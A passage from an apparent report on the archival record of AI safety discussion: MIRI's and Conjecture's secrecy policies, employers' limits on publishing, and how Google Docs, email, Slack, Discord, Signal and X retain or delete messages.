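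In 2020, the closed policy still covered most of MIRI's other research. MIRI said its researchers had written up some of this work publicly, but the public part did not represent the whole. The public work included two mathematical frameworks. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe how to divide a situation into an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. A historian who judged MIRI by these alone would get a misleading picture of how its researchers spent those years.

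MIRI staff later released some older writing, including a draft Yudkowsky wrote in 2017. They had wanted to publish it for years but had never produced a revision they liked, so they released it almost unedited, with reminders of its date. A staff member explained that MIRI had become less sure of the best way to a good future and now thought more candid conversation across the whole community would improve the odds. The argument for secrecy had assumed that MIRI's own research was the best hope, so it became much weaker when MIRI stopped believing that.

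By December 2024 MIRI had turned mainly to communications and policy. In *What is MIRI currently doing*, its communications staff said that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". In the EA Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a donor said that, as they understood it, MIRI had withheld most of its work for fear of information hazards, and thought this a poor way to raise money from the public. For projects too dangerous to describe, the donor asked MIRI to disclose at least the hours spent, the kind of project, whether it was still going and any later effect. The donor suggested that MIRI could describe the other projects and say what they had cost.

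A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that fear of speeding up AI had indeed led MIRI to close its research years before, but that it published no full list of its outputs because it wanted to be able to try many strange projects without justifying each one. The employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". Soares had dated the start of the failed project to 2017 and had largely given up on it by the end of 2020, so he and the employee may have been describing different phases of one effort or separate projects.

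In these later statements, MIRI neither withdrew the 2018 policy nor confirmed that it still applied. The employee described it as a stance MIRI had adopted years ago. Whether the policy still applies matters less for new work, because much less alignment research is going on, but it still matters for results from 2017 to 2021, which MIRI could publish but mostly has not.

### How far secrecy should go

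Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, wrote stricter rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) required staff to mark each project secret, private or public. They could discuss a secret project only with people named on a list, a private one only with certain groups, and a public one with anyone. The rules covered only information that might speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, and staff were not to use them to avoid embarrassment.

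Researchers chose private channels partly because the chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know a secret. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and their lapses are independent, the chance that all 30 do so is about 21% (0.95^30). At 99% each, the chance is 74%. Conjecture concluded that a company that tells all its employees its secrets should expect a leak.

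Conjecture's rules required staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth and keep it out of messages and documents where possible, which leaves much of the discussion unwritten. They also required each secret or private project to have a document listing who knew about it and what those people could safely tell others. If staff followed both rules, a future historian with access to Conjecture's files might learn who knew a secret but not how they had argued about it. Conjecture later said that many people in the field had supported the policy in conversation, but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one.

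A later LessWrong post asked individuals to go further. It argued that almost any idea about AI might help the wrong people, because many more researchers are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe. Its author wanted people to discuss such ideas only in private with trusted alignment researchers, but admitted that no suitable system for this existed. The post advised people to keep their ideas to themselves, which would mean that nobody wrote them down.

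Several commenters thought this would hurt safety more than it helped. Leo Gao answered that ideas that greatly improve AI are hard to find, and that researchers ignore most new ideas unless they come with strong experimental evidence. He also feared that people who were too scared to speak would become too scared to think. Another commenter added that people who never test or discuss an idea tend to overrate it. If they are right, much of what people withheld as dangerous was harmless, and some of it was wrong. But they were describing typical ideas, while Soares's case for secrecy depended on the rare idea that turns out to matter a great deal. Nobody can settle the disagreement from published work, because it leaves out the ideas in dispute.

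### Employers' rules

Conjecture also tried to get researchers to argue in public. Its secrecy rules covered technical information but left staff free to discuss how hard alignment was. At the end of 2022 it invited people from the main laboratories and research groups to debate that question in writing. Each debate took place in its own private Slack channel and lasted about two hours. Conjecture planned to publish the transcripts, and participants could edit them, remove sensitive passages or veto publication.

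Andrea Miotti, one of the organisers, introduced the published results in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (Miotti, 2023). Miotti believed that stating views in public makes it harder for people to change position without admitting it, and lets readers catch mistakes and build on earlier arguments. In their first account of the project, the organisers wrote that most of the people they approached had been very interested, but that many had then asked their organisations and reported that they would not get approval.

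A reader asked whether this applied to every organisation on the list. An organiser then gave more detail and admitted overgeneralising. Rohin Shah, the participant from Google's laboratory DeepMind, also said that his employer was not holding him back. The table combines the first account with these corrections.

| Organisation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Paul Christiano took part, and Conjecture published the discussion. |
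| None (independent) | John Wentworth took part, and the organisers prepared the discussion for publication. |
| DeepMind | Shah took part. He said that the organisers still had to tidy the transcript before he could send it for approval. |
| OpenAI | A researcher took part. OpenAI then strongly recommended that the researcher not publish, and the organisers withheld the transcript. |
| Anthropic | Staff said their company was very strict about public statements and wary of bad publicity, and did not take part. |
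| Open Philanthropy, FTX Future Fund (a charitable fund), MIRI | The people approached were not interested at the time. |

The corrected account gives two examples of employer pressure, at OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than a general pattern. Shah said that DeepMind reviewed what he published, but not heavily, and that his many forum comments showed he was free to discuss AI risk. The public learned of OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions through the organisers, and the companies might describe them differently. One reader suspected that cautious lawyers and personnel departments were a likelier cause than any real danger in what the researchers would have said, but offered no evidence.

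The published discussions show what the unpublished ones might have added. Conjecture published a summary and transcript of the 11 December 2022 exchange between Christiano and Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour. The OpenAI researcher's discussion also took place in writing. Unless someone has deleted it, there is a private record of what a researcher at a leading laboratory thought about alignment around the time ChatGPT appeared.

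### No time to write

MIRI's first reason for closing its research was that it was in a hurry. That reason has probably become more common as researchers have come to expect powerful AI sooner. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the field moves too fast for peer-reviewed journals and that researchers who expect human-level AI soon see writing papers as a poor use of their time. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs ARC, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might think there is too much to do to stand around writing.

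Such a researcher has nothing to hide and may happily explain the work to anyone who asks. The reasoning stays in chats and conversations only because nobody has spent the week it would take to write it up. Hilton was describing how one kind of researcher might think, so we can't infer from his remark how many do. Public forums partly solve the problem, since a LessWrong post takes less time to write than a journal article and anyone can read it. But a post still takes longer than a Slack message to colleagues who already know the background, and that difference will matter more if researchers think they have less time left.

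## What survives of a discussion held in Google Docs, email, Slack or Discord?

A researcher who answers a colleague on Slack instead of in a forum post still leaves a written record. Whether anyone can read such messages and documents ten years later depends on details such as who pays for the workspace or whose account owns a shared document. The companies that run these services publish most of the relevant rules, but the rules change. Since 2022, Slack has twice changed what free users can see or keep.

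### Google Docs

Each Google Doc has an owner, normally the person who created it, who can let named people view, comment on or edit it, or open it to anyone who has the link. The Share button brings up a list of everyone with permission, according to *Advanced Collaboration in Google Docs*, part of a free OpenStax textbook. A historian could use that list like the circulation list on an old memo. It shows who could have read the draft, but not who did, and it omits anyone who came in through an open link.

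A document with an open link is only weakly public. Search engines don't normally find it unless somebody has posted the link on a web page, and the owner can withdraw access at any time, after which the link leads to a form for requesting permission. A group of researchers once published an alignment post with links to a Google Doc that nobody else could open. When a reader told them, they explained that the links were left over from their draft, where they had pointed to section headings, and replaced them. Until then, readers could tell only that a draft existed.

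People with view-only access to a Google Doc do not see the comments in its margin. An author can therefore make a draft public and still keep the discussion of it private, perhaps without meaning to.

Google Docs keeps comment threads after users resolve them. According to Google's *Use comments, action items, & emoji reactions*, when a user "resolves" a comment at the end of a discussion, the thread leaves the margin, but anyone who can comment on the document can find it in a side panel and reopen it. Users can also delete comments, and deleted comments do not go to the panel.

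Google Docs limits how many comments a document can hold. Heavily annotated drafts, like those Wei Dai described in 2019, are the most likely to reach the limit. When one does, Google tells users to copy it without the resolved comments, which stay in the original, and continue in the copy. The discussion can therefore end up split between two files, and someone who saves only the later one loses the early objections, including those that persuaded the author.

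Google Docs also keeps a version history, which records who changed the text and when. For people inside the document, this is a richer source than the old mailing lists ever offered, because they can watch a paragraph change from one week to the next. It has several weak points, which Google's *Find what's changed in a file* sets out:

- Only people with permission to edit can see it. An outside reviewer who can only comment cannot.
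- Google occasionally merges revisions, so an intermediate state of the text may disappear. An older edition of Google's help page gave the reason as saving storage space.
- Users can protect a version from merging by giving it a name, but a document can have at most 40 named versions.
- The owner can permanently delete every version that nobody has named.

Any editor of a Google Doc can copy an old version into a separate document without the owner's help, as Exame's *Como recuperar um trecho apagado no Google Docs* (2026) explains. A co-author who did this before the owner cleared the history would still have the early draft, but few people make copies to preserve a historical record.

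The larger danger to a Google Doc is that its owner's account will be deleted. When an employer deletes a departing employee's account, the documents that person owned are deleted too, including ones colleagues are still using, unless somebody transfers them first. Administrators have 20 days to restore the files, according to Google's *Restore a deleted user's Drive files*. Files in a shared drive survive because they belong to the organisation.

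Transferring the files does not save everything either. Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization* describes a box that administrators tick to include files the employee never shared. If they leave it unticked, those files are the most at risk. The transfer can also separate a shared file from its private folder, and the new owner then has to know a search command to find it. A laboratory could hold such a document for years without its staff finding it.

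The rules differ for small groups that signed up by verifying an email address instead of a web domain. If such a group removes a member, the member's account becomes a personal one, and the member keeps the files unless the group has transferred them. A volunteer group may lose its planning documents this way.

Since 1 December 2023, Google has been able to delete a personal account, with everything in it, if nobody has used it for two years. Reading one email or watching one YouTube video while signed in counts as use. Google sends warnings first and exempts some accounts, including any that holds a gift card with money on it. A similar two-year rule covers school and university accounts under Google's education terms. So if a student wrote an influential draft in 2016 and then abandoned the account that owned it, the draft may have disappeared for everyone, including readers who had the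 link.

### A draft beside its published version

Outsiders can seldom compare a private draft with the published version, but in early 2023 they could do so for *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's essay on how it meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shared a draft with Nate Soares of MIRI, who commented on it. After OpenAI published the essay, Soares posted his comments passage by passage, each between the draft wording and the final wording. The four passages in the table show the range of what happened. "Continuous deployment" in the table means releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and learning from each.

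| Draft | Soares's comment | Published essay |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance of benefits and harms from releasing models shifted, OpenAI would significantly change its plans. | This was too vague to understand, and he wanted it spelled out. | OpenAI specified that it meant its plans "around continuous deployment". |
| Progress on safety and on capabilities often has to happen together. | Capabilities were far ahead of alignment, and "we die" if that ratio continues. | OpenAI added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. |
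| A sentence, redacted in Soares's post, referred back to OpenAI's earlier statement of its approach to alignment research. | The approach basically would not work unless early systems were already very aligned. | OpenAI deleted the sentence. |
| A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. | He doubted that continuous deployment would smooth out the sharp changes he expected. | OpenAI left the sentence unchanged. |

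Someone who has only the published essay can't tell that a sentence was deleted or that the one about ratios was added. Even with the comparison, we can't be sure that Soares caused the changes. They fit his comments closely, but OpenAI also thanked other people for reviewing drafts, and one of them may have made the same points. Soares's impression was that Altman had cut text and loosened some phrases to fit more views, but hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to change his own mind on the main disagreements. The post doesn't include Altman's reasons for accepting some suggestions and not others.

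The draft is incomplete because Soares redacted some passages at Altman's request. Soares did not want to publish someone's old private drafts merely because they had been sent to him. Readers can tell roughly where the redacted statements stood and sometimes what they were about, but not how they were worded. One redacted passage is the draft version of a line about the importance of sharing information about progress with the public.

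Soares also corrected typos and added links before posting his comments. He added "blunter" versions of many of them because he suspected that his notes of agreement had made deep differences sound minor. His original comment on Altman's sentence about OpenAI becoming more cautious as its systems approached AGI was "+1". In the later addition, he wrote that OpenAI did not look likely to live up to the essay's admirable phrases and was on track "to get everyone killed". He kept the original comments separate from the additions, so a historian can tell what Altman read in the draft from what Soares wished he had written there. The draft alone, even with every comment intact, would have given a misleading picture of what Soares thought of the company.

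Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) began as a set of Google Docs that circulated privately. In it, Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that advanced AI might arrive as a collection of specialised services rather than as one agent with its own goals. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published the finished text, so anyone can now cite the argument and attack it. But the book-length report doesn't show what readers wrote in the margins of the original documents, or which parts Drexler rewrote because of their comments.

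Publication still made a real difference to outsiders, because they can check what Drexler wrote. In an online discussion of private documents, one participant recalled hearing about very large files on AI strategy that allegedly existed inside OpenAI and MIRI, and thought that people basically trusted the process behind them. Another had seen such trust only towards MIRI and thought it was bad. The first admitted to giving a little more weight to a person's forecast on hearing that they had written 200 pages about it. People who don't know the writer have no reason to do so, and they cannot check the pages.

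### Email

More people hold copies of an email thread than of a Google Doc. Every recipient has one, so a thread among five researchers at five organisations survives as long as one of their mailboxes does. Each message is as easy to date and attribute as a post on the old mailing lists. But no index shows that a private thread exists, and outsiders usually learn of one only when a participant mentions it or it comes out in a court case.

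Most people who write about AI safety at work use an employer's account, so the employer controls the mailbox. Employers can set schedules that delete old mail after a fixed time, and outsiders rarely know what schedule a given laboratory has chosen. People on the same thread may have employers with different schedules.

What survives after an employee leaves depends largely on what an administrator does that week. On Google's business service, deleting the account deletes the mailbox unless somebody has moved its contents, although an administrator can restore the account for 20 days. The organisation can instead keep the mail by suspending the account or paying for a cheaper archive licence. If it allows employees to download their data, the person leaving can take a copy of their messages and documents.

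An employer's retention rules do not necessarily protect a former employee's mail. Companies often use Google Vault, a tool for keeping and searching staff data, to preserve messages for a set period. When an administrator deletes a user, Vault's rules stop applying to that person's data. Google may then purge the data immediately, and restoring the account the next day would not bring it back. Mail under a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve material for a lawsuit, is safer because the system won't let an administrator delete the user until someone lifts the hold. A former employee's mail about a safety dispute may therefore survive because a lawyer needed it, while the rest of the mailbox is lost.

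The two-year rule applies to personal mail, and Google's *Updating our inactive account policies* lists Gmail among the contents Google may delete. A user can name trusted contacts to receive the data when the account becomes inactive. If a user dies without doing so, Google may in certain circumstances give the family some of the contents. Families have often given a scientist's letters to a library decades after the scientist's death, but letters in an abandoned Gmail account may be at risk after only about two years.

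### Slack on a free plan

A Slack workspace belongs to its owner, who may be an employer or the person who set it up. How much of its content Slack keeps depends largely on whether the workspace has a paid plan.

Until 1 September 2022, a free Slack workspace showed its most recent 10,000 messages. From that date, it showed messages from the past 90 days. Slack said in *Everything that you need to know about our first price change* (2022) that most active free teams would see more of their history as a result. The two limits are equal at about 111 messages a day (10,000 ÷ 90), so busier groups could see more after the change and quieter groups less. At its 2019 rate, the LessWrong Slack would have shown between four and seven weeks of messages under the old limit and nearly thirteen under the new one. A reading group that wrote 20 messages a week could have looked back more than nine years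 before the change, but only 90 days, or about 260 messages, after it.

*Examining Slack's New Free Plan Restrictions and Motivations* (2022), published on TidBITS, a site about Apple products, describes its writer's reaction to the changes. He ran three free workspaces and was annoyed at first, but then realized he could not remember the last time he had searched any of them. He concluded that "Slack's a river, not a lake." That is a sensible view of a family chat or a small team's banter, but less so of a research group's workspace, where someone may later want to know why the group dropped a project. Members who never look back also have little reason to save anything.

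For two years Slack only hid the older messages on free workspaces, and they all came back if the owner upgraded to a paid plan. On 26 August 2024 Slack began deleting messages and files more than a year old from free workspaces. Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces* states that nobody can restore them afterwards. Owners can now choose only between keeping messages for a year and deleting them after 90 days, according to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces*.

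If nobody has ever exported or paid for a free Slack workspace opened on 4 September 2015, then on 4 December 2026 its members can read only the last 90 days of messages, back to about 5 September 2026. That is about 2% of the workspace's lifetime. Slack holds a further 275 days, back to about 4 December 2025, and would show them if the owner upgraded. The ten years and three months of messages before that, 91% of the workspace's lifetime, have been deleted or are due to be, and more messages pass the one-year limit every day. Slack writes that such messages "may be deleted" in its notice, but that they "will be permanently deleted" in its list of limits.

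The LessWrong Slack opened in that month and would be in this position unless its owners paid or made an export. Its activity had fallen steeply by 2024, so most of its messages date from the period that Slack deletes, and the share of messages lost would be larger than the share of days lost.

The owners of such a workspace could have saved much of it for free. A reader commenting on TidBITS's *Slack to Stop Storing Historical Content for Free Workspaces* found that an administrator could download the full text of a free workspace's public channels without subscribing. Slack calls a channel "public" if every member of the workspace can join it, so these channels were still private in the sense used here. The download is in JSON, a format meant for programs, and the next question in the thread was how to make it readable. Another reader described a community of learners whose former sponsor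 had asked how to preserve almost a decade of discussion and was told to buy a licence for each of 5,000 users. The archive disappeared over the following months.

### Exports and paid plans

According to Slack's *Export your workspace data*, mainly owners and administrators can export conversations, so an ordinary member who wants to keep one has to copy it by hand or use a third-party tool. The exported files contain links to attachments but not the attachments themselves, so an otherwise complete transcript may lack the PDF that everyone was arguing about. On a free plan, even the links go back only 90 days.

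Private channels and direct messages are harder to export. On the free plan and on Pro, the cheapest paid plan, Slack rejects a workspace owner's application to export them unless the owner can show legal process, the members' consent, or a legal right or duty to have the data. On the next plan up, Business+, the owner can apply for a tool that exports every conversation. These restrictions protect members, who may have written direct messages they would not want the owner to read, but they also make the most candid exchanges the least likely to be archived.

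Abbott (2025), in *Buyer beware*, reports hearing of organisations that upgraded for a month to export their data but had their applications refused. This is weak evidence, because Abbott gives no figures and writes for Zulip, a competitor that helps groups leave Slack. The same article has a better-documented example in the community behind Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software on many computers. The community had more than 10,000 active members a month and used a plan that Slack had donated. In June 2025 its organisers learned that they would lose the plan in less than a week. They could export the public channels themselves, but had to plead with members to save the private ones individually. Slack's parent company, Salesforce, later postponed the downgrade.

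The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports Kubernetes, told members of its own Slack workspace to expect a move to the free plan too. It said it had backups of every message but could not currently search them (CNCF, 2025). That would make ten years of technical argument inaccessible in practice, even though the foundation has no wish to hide it.

If an AI safety group loses its funding and drops from a paid Slack plan to the free one, Slack deletes anything more than a year old, and the group may have nobody to negotiate for it. Registered charities may get a paid plan free or at a discount, which would protect their history while they stay on it. An informal discussion group is less likely to qualify.

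On paid plans the default runs the other way, and Slack keeps messages for the lifetime of the workspace. Slack displays OpenAI's logo among those of its customers, and a company of that size presumably pays. Unless its administrators have chosen otherwise, its messages from years ago should still be there, as a closed record. But administrators have many ways to choose otherwise:

- They can delete messages after a fixed period, for the whole workspace or for one conversation.
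- They can let members set their own deletion period for private channels and direct messages.
- They can keep messages but not the record of edits, so that a later reader sees only the final wording.
- On the more expensive plans, they can remove messages from members' view and keep them available for export, so that an employer still has what its staff can no longer read.

If someone deletes a whole channel, its messages go regardless of any of these settings.

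When two organisations share a Slack channel, each one's retention setting applies only to messages from its own members. If a laboratory deletes messages after 90 days and an outside institute keeps everything, the institute will eventually have only its own side of the discussion.

### Discord and disappearing messages

Discord has no equivalent of Slack's 90-day limit. Messages stay on a server until someone deletes them, and new members can usually scroll back to the beginning. For a volunteer group with no budget, that makes Discord a better archive than a free Slack workspace, at least while the server exists. The owner can delete the server at any time, which erases the history for everyone because all members read the same copy. When a member deletes their account, their messages remain under a generic "Deleted User" label, so a historian could follow an argument to its end without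 knowing who took part.

Members can ask Discord for their personal data, which includes the messages they sent but not the replies. Copying a whole conversation is harder. Discord's terms of service prohibit automated copying of content (scraping) without the company's written consent, and its rules forbid members from automating their own accounts. A server's owner can instead install a bot, a program that reads the server through Discord's API with the permissions the owner gives it. Ordinary members have used export tools anyway, at some risk to their accounts.

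Since a change Discord announced in late 2023, links to uploaded files stop working outside the service after about a day. The app renews the links for its own users, so members don't notice. But an export that saved links to images and papers instead of the files themselves will soon contain dead links.

Search engines cannot index Discord conversations, because readers have to log in and join. Some owners use outside services to copy chosen channels onto ordinary web pages, but this is rare, so an outsider searching for a topic will normally find an invitation at best. An outsider with a working invitation can join, search the server and read years of discussion. A large open server, such as the one for viewers of Rob Miles's videos, is therefore closer to a public record that search engines miss than to a closed one. It becomes closed to outsiders as soon as the owner stops accepting new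 members.

Some services go further and let users delete messages automatically. In Signal, an encrypted messaging app, people in a chat can set a timer from a few seconds to four weeks, after which each message disappears from all their phones. Signal's servers keep no readable copy, so unless somebody took a screenshot, nothing remains for an owner to open or a court to demand. Historians will have no more record of the exchange than of a conversation in person. Deleting messages may still be the right choice for a sensitive personnel matter or a possible information hazard.

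### The channels compared

The table gives the rules under default settings as of late 2026. "Member" means a participant who is not an owner or administrator.

| Channel | Who holds the record | What goes by default | What a member can export | What an outsider can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Docs | The owner's account, or the organisation if the file is in a shared drive | Everything in a personal account after two years without use; a deleted work account's untransferred files after 20 days | A copy of the text, unless the owner has blocked copying; old versions only with permission to edit | Documents with an open link, if someone has posted the link; usually no comments |
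| Email | Every sender and recipient, or their employers | A personal Gmail account after two years without use; a work mailbox when the employer deletes the account | Their own mailbox, if the employer allows it | Nothing, unless a participant or a court releases it |
| Slack, free plan | The workspace owner, on Slack's servers | Messages out of view after 90 days, and deletion after one year | Nothing through Slack's own tools | Nothing |
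| Slack, paid plan | The workspace owner, on Slack's servers | Nothing, unless an administrator sets a shorter period | Nothing through Slack's own tools | Nothing |
| Discord | The server owner, on Discord's servers | Nothing, until someone deletes the message, channel or server | The messages they sent | An invitation, if the group advertises one |
| Signal with a timer | The participants' phones | Every message, within four weeks at most | Whatever they copy before the timer ends | Nothing |

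## What has been lost from Twitter/X, and what can still be searched?

Unlike Slack or Google Docs, Twitter (now X) was public from the start. Until 2023, people could read most of its posts without an account, and researchers could download them by the million. But arguments on Twitter can still be lost when users delete posts or the company suspends accounts. In 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company also began charging researchers to collect the posts that remain.

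### How a public argument develops holes

A post disappears from public view if its author deletes it, deletes the account, or "protects" the account, which restricts its posts to followers the author has approved. X can also suspend an account, which hides all its posts from everyone else. The owner of a protected account can make its posts public again in seconds, but a deleted post is lost unless somebody copied it.

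Users can also change their account names. Links to individual posts keep working because each post has a fixed number, but older replies still address the person by the old name, which a stranger may since have taken.

Posts are usually short, so people who want to say more write a "thread", a series of posts in which each one replies to the last. Other people can reply to any post in the series. Unlike a reply on the old mailing lists, a reply on X doesn't normally repeat the passage it disputes. Users can also "quote" a post, but X fetches the quoted text from the original, so the quotation goes blank if the original is no longer available.

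One missing post can make the rest of an exchange hard to follow. If each post in a ten-post exchange had an independent 5% chance of disappearing, the whole exchange would have about a 60% chance of surviving (0.95^10). Real losses are not independent, because deleting an account removes all its posts. More exchanges therefore survive whole than this calculation implies, but many of the damaged ones have lost everything that one person said. If a critic deletes their X account, as su3su2u1 did on Tumblr, the replies stay up without the posts they were answering.

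### How many posts disappear

In *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center measured how fast tweets vanish. From 8 March to 27 April 2023 they collected 3,000 public tweets every half hour through Twitter's API, 4.8 million in all, and then checked daily until 15 June whether each was still visible.

By the end of the study, 18% of the sampled tweets were no longer publicly visible. For 7% of the sample, the account was still up and only the tweet was gone. For the other 11%, the whole account had been deleted, made private or suspended. Twitter's API returned the same error in all three cases, so the data don't show how many of those tweets were gone for good.

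Most of the losses came early, with about 3% of tweets gone within a day, 10% within a week and 15% within a month. About 6% of the sample disappeared and then reappeared, and nine in ten of those were still visible in June. A historian who finds a post missing may find it by looking again a few months later.

inkdroid's *delete forensics* (2017), an older blog post, found much the same in a smaller collection of tweets about Unite the Right, a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Most of the missing tweets seemed to be gone because Twitter had suspended the accounts, and several that had looked deleted in an earlier check were visible again. Pictures and videos from the missing tweets still seemed to be available at their own web addresses, so at that time a researcher's chart might have stayed online after the post that explained it was gone.

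The losses are larger over longer periods. Axios' *#BlackLivesMatter tweets vanishing* (2023) reports another Pew analysis, which found that about 35% of tweets with that hashtag from 2013 to 2021 were gone by June 2023. Age is only one possible reason, since tweets about a bitter political dispute probably lead to more deletions and account suspensions than most, and some users left Twitter after Musk took over.

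Ordinary web pages disappear too, and Chapekis and colleagues measured this with a sample of just under a million pages. The table shows some of their results beside the figures for tweets.

| What Pew checked | When | Share no longer available |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets from March and April 2023 | June 2023 | 18% |
| #BlackLivesMatter tweets from 2013 to 2021 | June 2023 | About 35% |
| Web pages that existed in 2013 | October 2023 | 38% |
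| Web pages that existed in 2021 | October 2023 | 22% |
| Web pages that existed in 2023 | October 2023 | 8% |

The tweets in the first row had at most about three months to disappear, so Twitter lost recent material much faster than the web in general did. The two may not differ much for material several years old.

Chapekis and colleagues sorted tweets by language and type of account, not by the author's profession, so none of these rates is specific to AI researchers. Their results suggest that researchers' tweets last better than average in the first few months. Only 9% of tweets from verified accounts disappeared, against 21% from unverified ones. Replies, which make up much of any technical argument, disappeared in 12% of cases. The accounts behind missing tweets also tended to be newer and to have fewer followers. But people can still delete accounts they have had for years, and a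 three-month study would capture little of that risk.

Such counts also give every post equal weight, so they can't show whether the lost posts were important. Losing the only post in which a researcher conceded a point matters more to a historian than losing a thousand jokes.

### The end of free access

Twitter opened its API in September 2006, about six months after the site launched, and it was free for most purposes. Academics wrote thousands of papers using its data. Sources differ on how much they could collect. Reuters, in a November 2023 story carried by The Japan Times, reported about 10 million tweets a month, while Nieman Lab's *Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing a big chunk of Internet research* (2023) gives 100 million.

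The two figures probably describe different tools. Approved academics could search Twitter's whole archive and download up to 10 million tweets a month from it, while anyone could receive a free live sample of about 1% of new tweets. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics and journalists who defend the right to study technology companies, calculated that a tenth of all tweets came to roughly a billion a month in March 2023, so 1% would be about 100 million. The archive search was more valuable to historians, because a live sample contains no tweets from before the day they start collecting it.

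In February 2023 Twitter announced that free access to its API would end on 9 February. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, joined more than 83 other organisations and 450 individuals in asking the company to reconsider. Twitter postponed the date several times and published its new prices on 29 March. It also said it was looking for new ways to serve academics, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023), but meanwhile it cut off users who did not pay.

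The cheapest plan that allowed users to read tweets cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets. Access on the old scale required an "Enterprise" plan, which cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. By the Coalition's figures, even the most expensive of these would have supplied only about 200 million tweets a month. The Coalition complained that nobody could study even a group as small as the 535 members of the US Congress any more. On the $100 plan, a historian could have collected 25 tweets a month from each of the roughly 400 people who worked full-time in AI safety in 2022.

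In September 2023 the Coalition surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. They reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies because of Musk's restrictions. Dang, the Reuters reporter, wrote that most of them also feared that X would sue them. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, put the share who feared being sued at about half or a little more in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). According to notes on a later conference talk, published on snurb.info, the survey covered 168 research groups, and some 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms.

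The Coalition was campaigning against the change, and people whose work had suffered had more reason to answer, so we can't use the survey to estimate what proportion of all Twitter research stopped. It is better evidence that many particular projects did. One was Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, which stopped working without the API. The fear of lawsuits also had some basis. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023 after the group reported on hate speech on the platform. A judge later dismissed the case and, as Tech Policy Press' *The future of platform research depends on collective action* recounts, found that X had sued "to punish CCDH for criticism, and perhaps to dissuade others".

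Lukito said in 2023 that all research on Twitter had "effectively ended". That was too strong even then, since some researchers carried on under the paid plans. But they had so few posts to work with that she doubted their results would apply more widely.

Libraries had collected some tweets before the cut-off. The German National Library tried to archive German-language Twitter, with the Coalition's support. The Library of Congress collected every public tweet from 2006 to the end of 2017, and only selected ones after that, but it has not opened the collection to readers. If it ever does, historians could recover much of what AI researchers posted before 2018.

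### What researchers can collect in late 2026

Small collections have become much cheaper. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) describes X's move from fixed plans, which by then cost $200 or $5,000, to a system where customers buy credit and pay for each item they fetch. In July 2026 X charged half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile. Customers can read at most 3 million posts a month this way and need an Enterprise plan to read more, according to X's current pricing page.

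10,000 posts, which cost $100 in 2023, would therefore cost $50. Academics who wanted the old free allowance of 10 million posts would pay $50,000 and need four months to collect them. But a history of AI safety needs far fewer. The larger collection behind the interactive Extropians site has 256,000 messages, and the same number of X posts would cost $1,280. A historian with a small grant could afford that, if X's search returned the older posts.

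The historian could not then put the posts online for everyone, as the programmer did with the Extropians messages. The API comes with a contract, and several of its terms restrict what customers may share:

- Under X's *Developer Policy*, a dataset for other people may contain only the identifying numbers of posts, apart from small exceptions.
- Nobody may give one recipient more than 1.5 million of these numbers in 30 days without written permission.
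- Researchers may hand over small batches of full posts by non-automated means, such as a spreadsheet. The Developer Policy sets the limit at 500 a day for each person, but X's *Restricted use cases* allows 50,000.
- That second page also tells researchers not to attach such files to a blog post or put them in a public code repository.

The two pages also conflict on what academics may share. Under one, they may share any number of identifiers for non-commercial research, while under the other they may share only as many as the research needs, and only if X has approved the research in writing. A cautious university lawyer would presumably follow the stricter version.

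People who receive a dataset as a list of post IDs have to fetch the posts from X again, which researchers call "rehydrating" the dataset. X returns only the posts that are still public. If 18% of the posts in a list of 1,000 are no longer public, anyone rehydrating it gets 820 and cannot check what the original researchers concluded from the other 180.

The first team cannot simply keep its own copies either, because X's Developer Policy requires customers to delete or change stored posts when the originals are deleted, made private or suspended. They must do this as soon as reasonably possible, or within 24 hours of a request from X or the author. Under X's *Developer Agreement*, anyone whose API access X terminates must delete all X data within ten business days. Commercial archiving services work under the same rules. According to CivicPlus' *User Privacy Restrictions On X (Twitter) Content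 FAQs*, a help page for one such service, the company will warn customers and then remove the affected records from their archives.

These terms protect people as well as the company's revenue. Someone who regrets a careless remark or has been harassed has good reason to want every copy deleted, including any in a historian's archive. But the same rules apply when a public figure deletes a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

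X also restricts the purposes of research. It accepts academic work on trends in public conversation, but it forbids customers to investigate, track or profile individual users. A history of what a few named researchers argued over ten years could be allowed or forbidden, and X decides which. Many people who discuss AI risk also use one name on X and another elsewhere. A historian would need a person's consent to link the two names, unless the link rested on public information that the person would expect others to use in that way.

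Scraping carries a heavier penalty. X warns developers that it leads to permanent suspension.

Anyone can still read posts by hand, though doing so without an account has become harder. In the summer of 2023 Twitter began requiring visitors to log in, then relaxed the rule for single posts. Accounts are free, and a reader with one can search for a known person's posts from a given month and copy out what matters. This works for checking whether someone said a particular thing, but it is a slow way to discover who first raised an objection, because the historian has to guess the right words and people in advance.

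### What European law has opened

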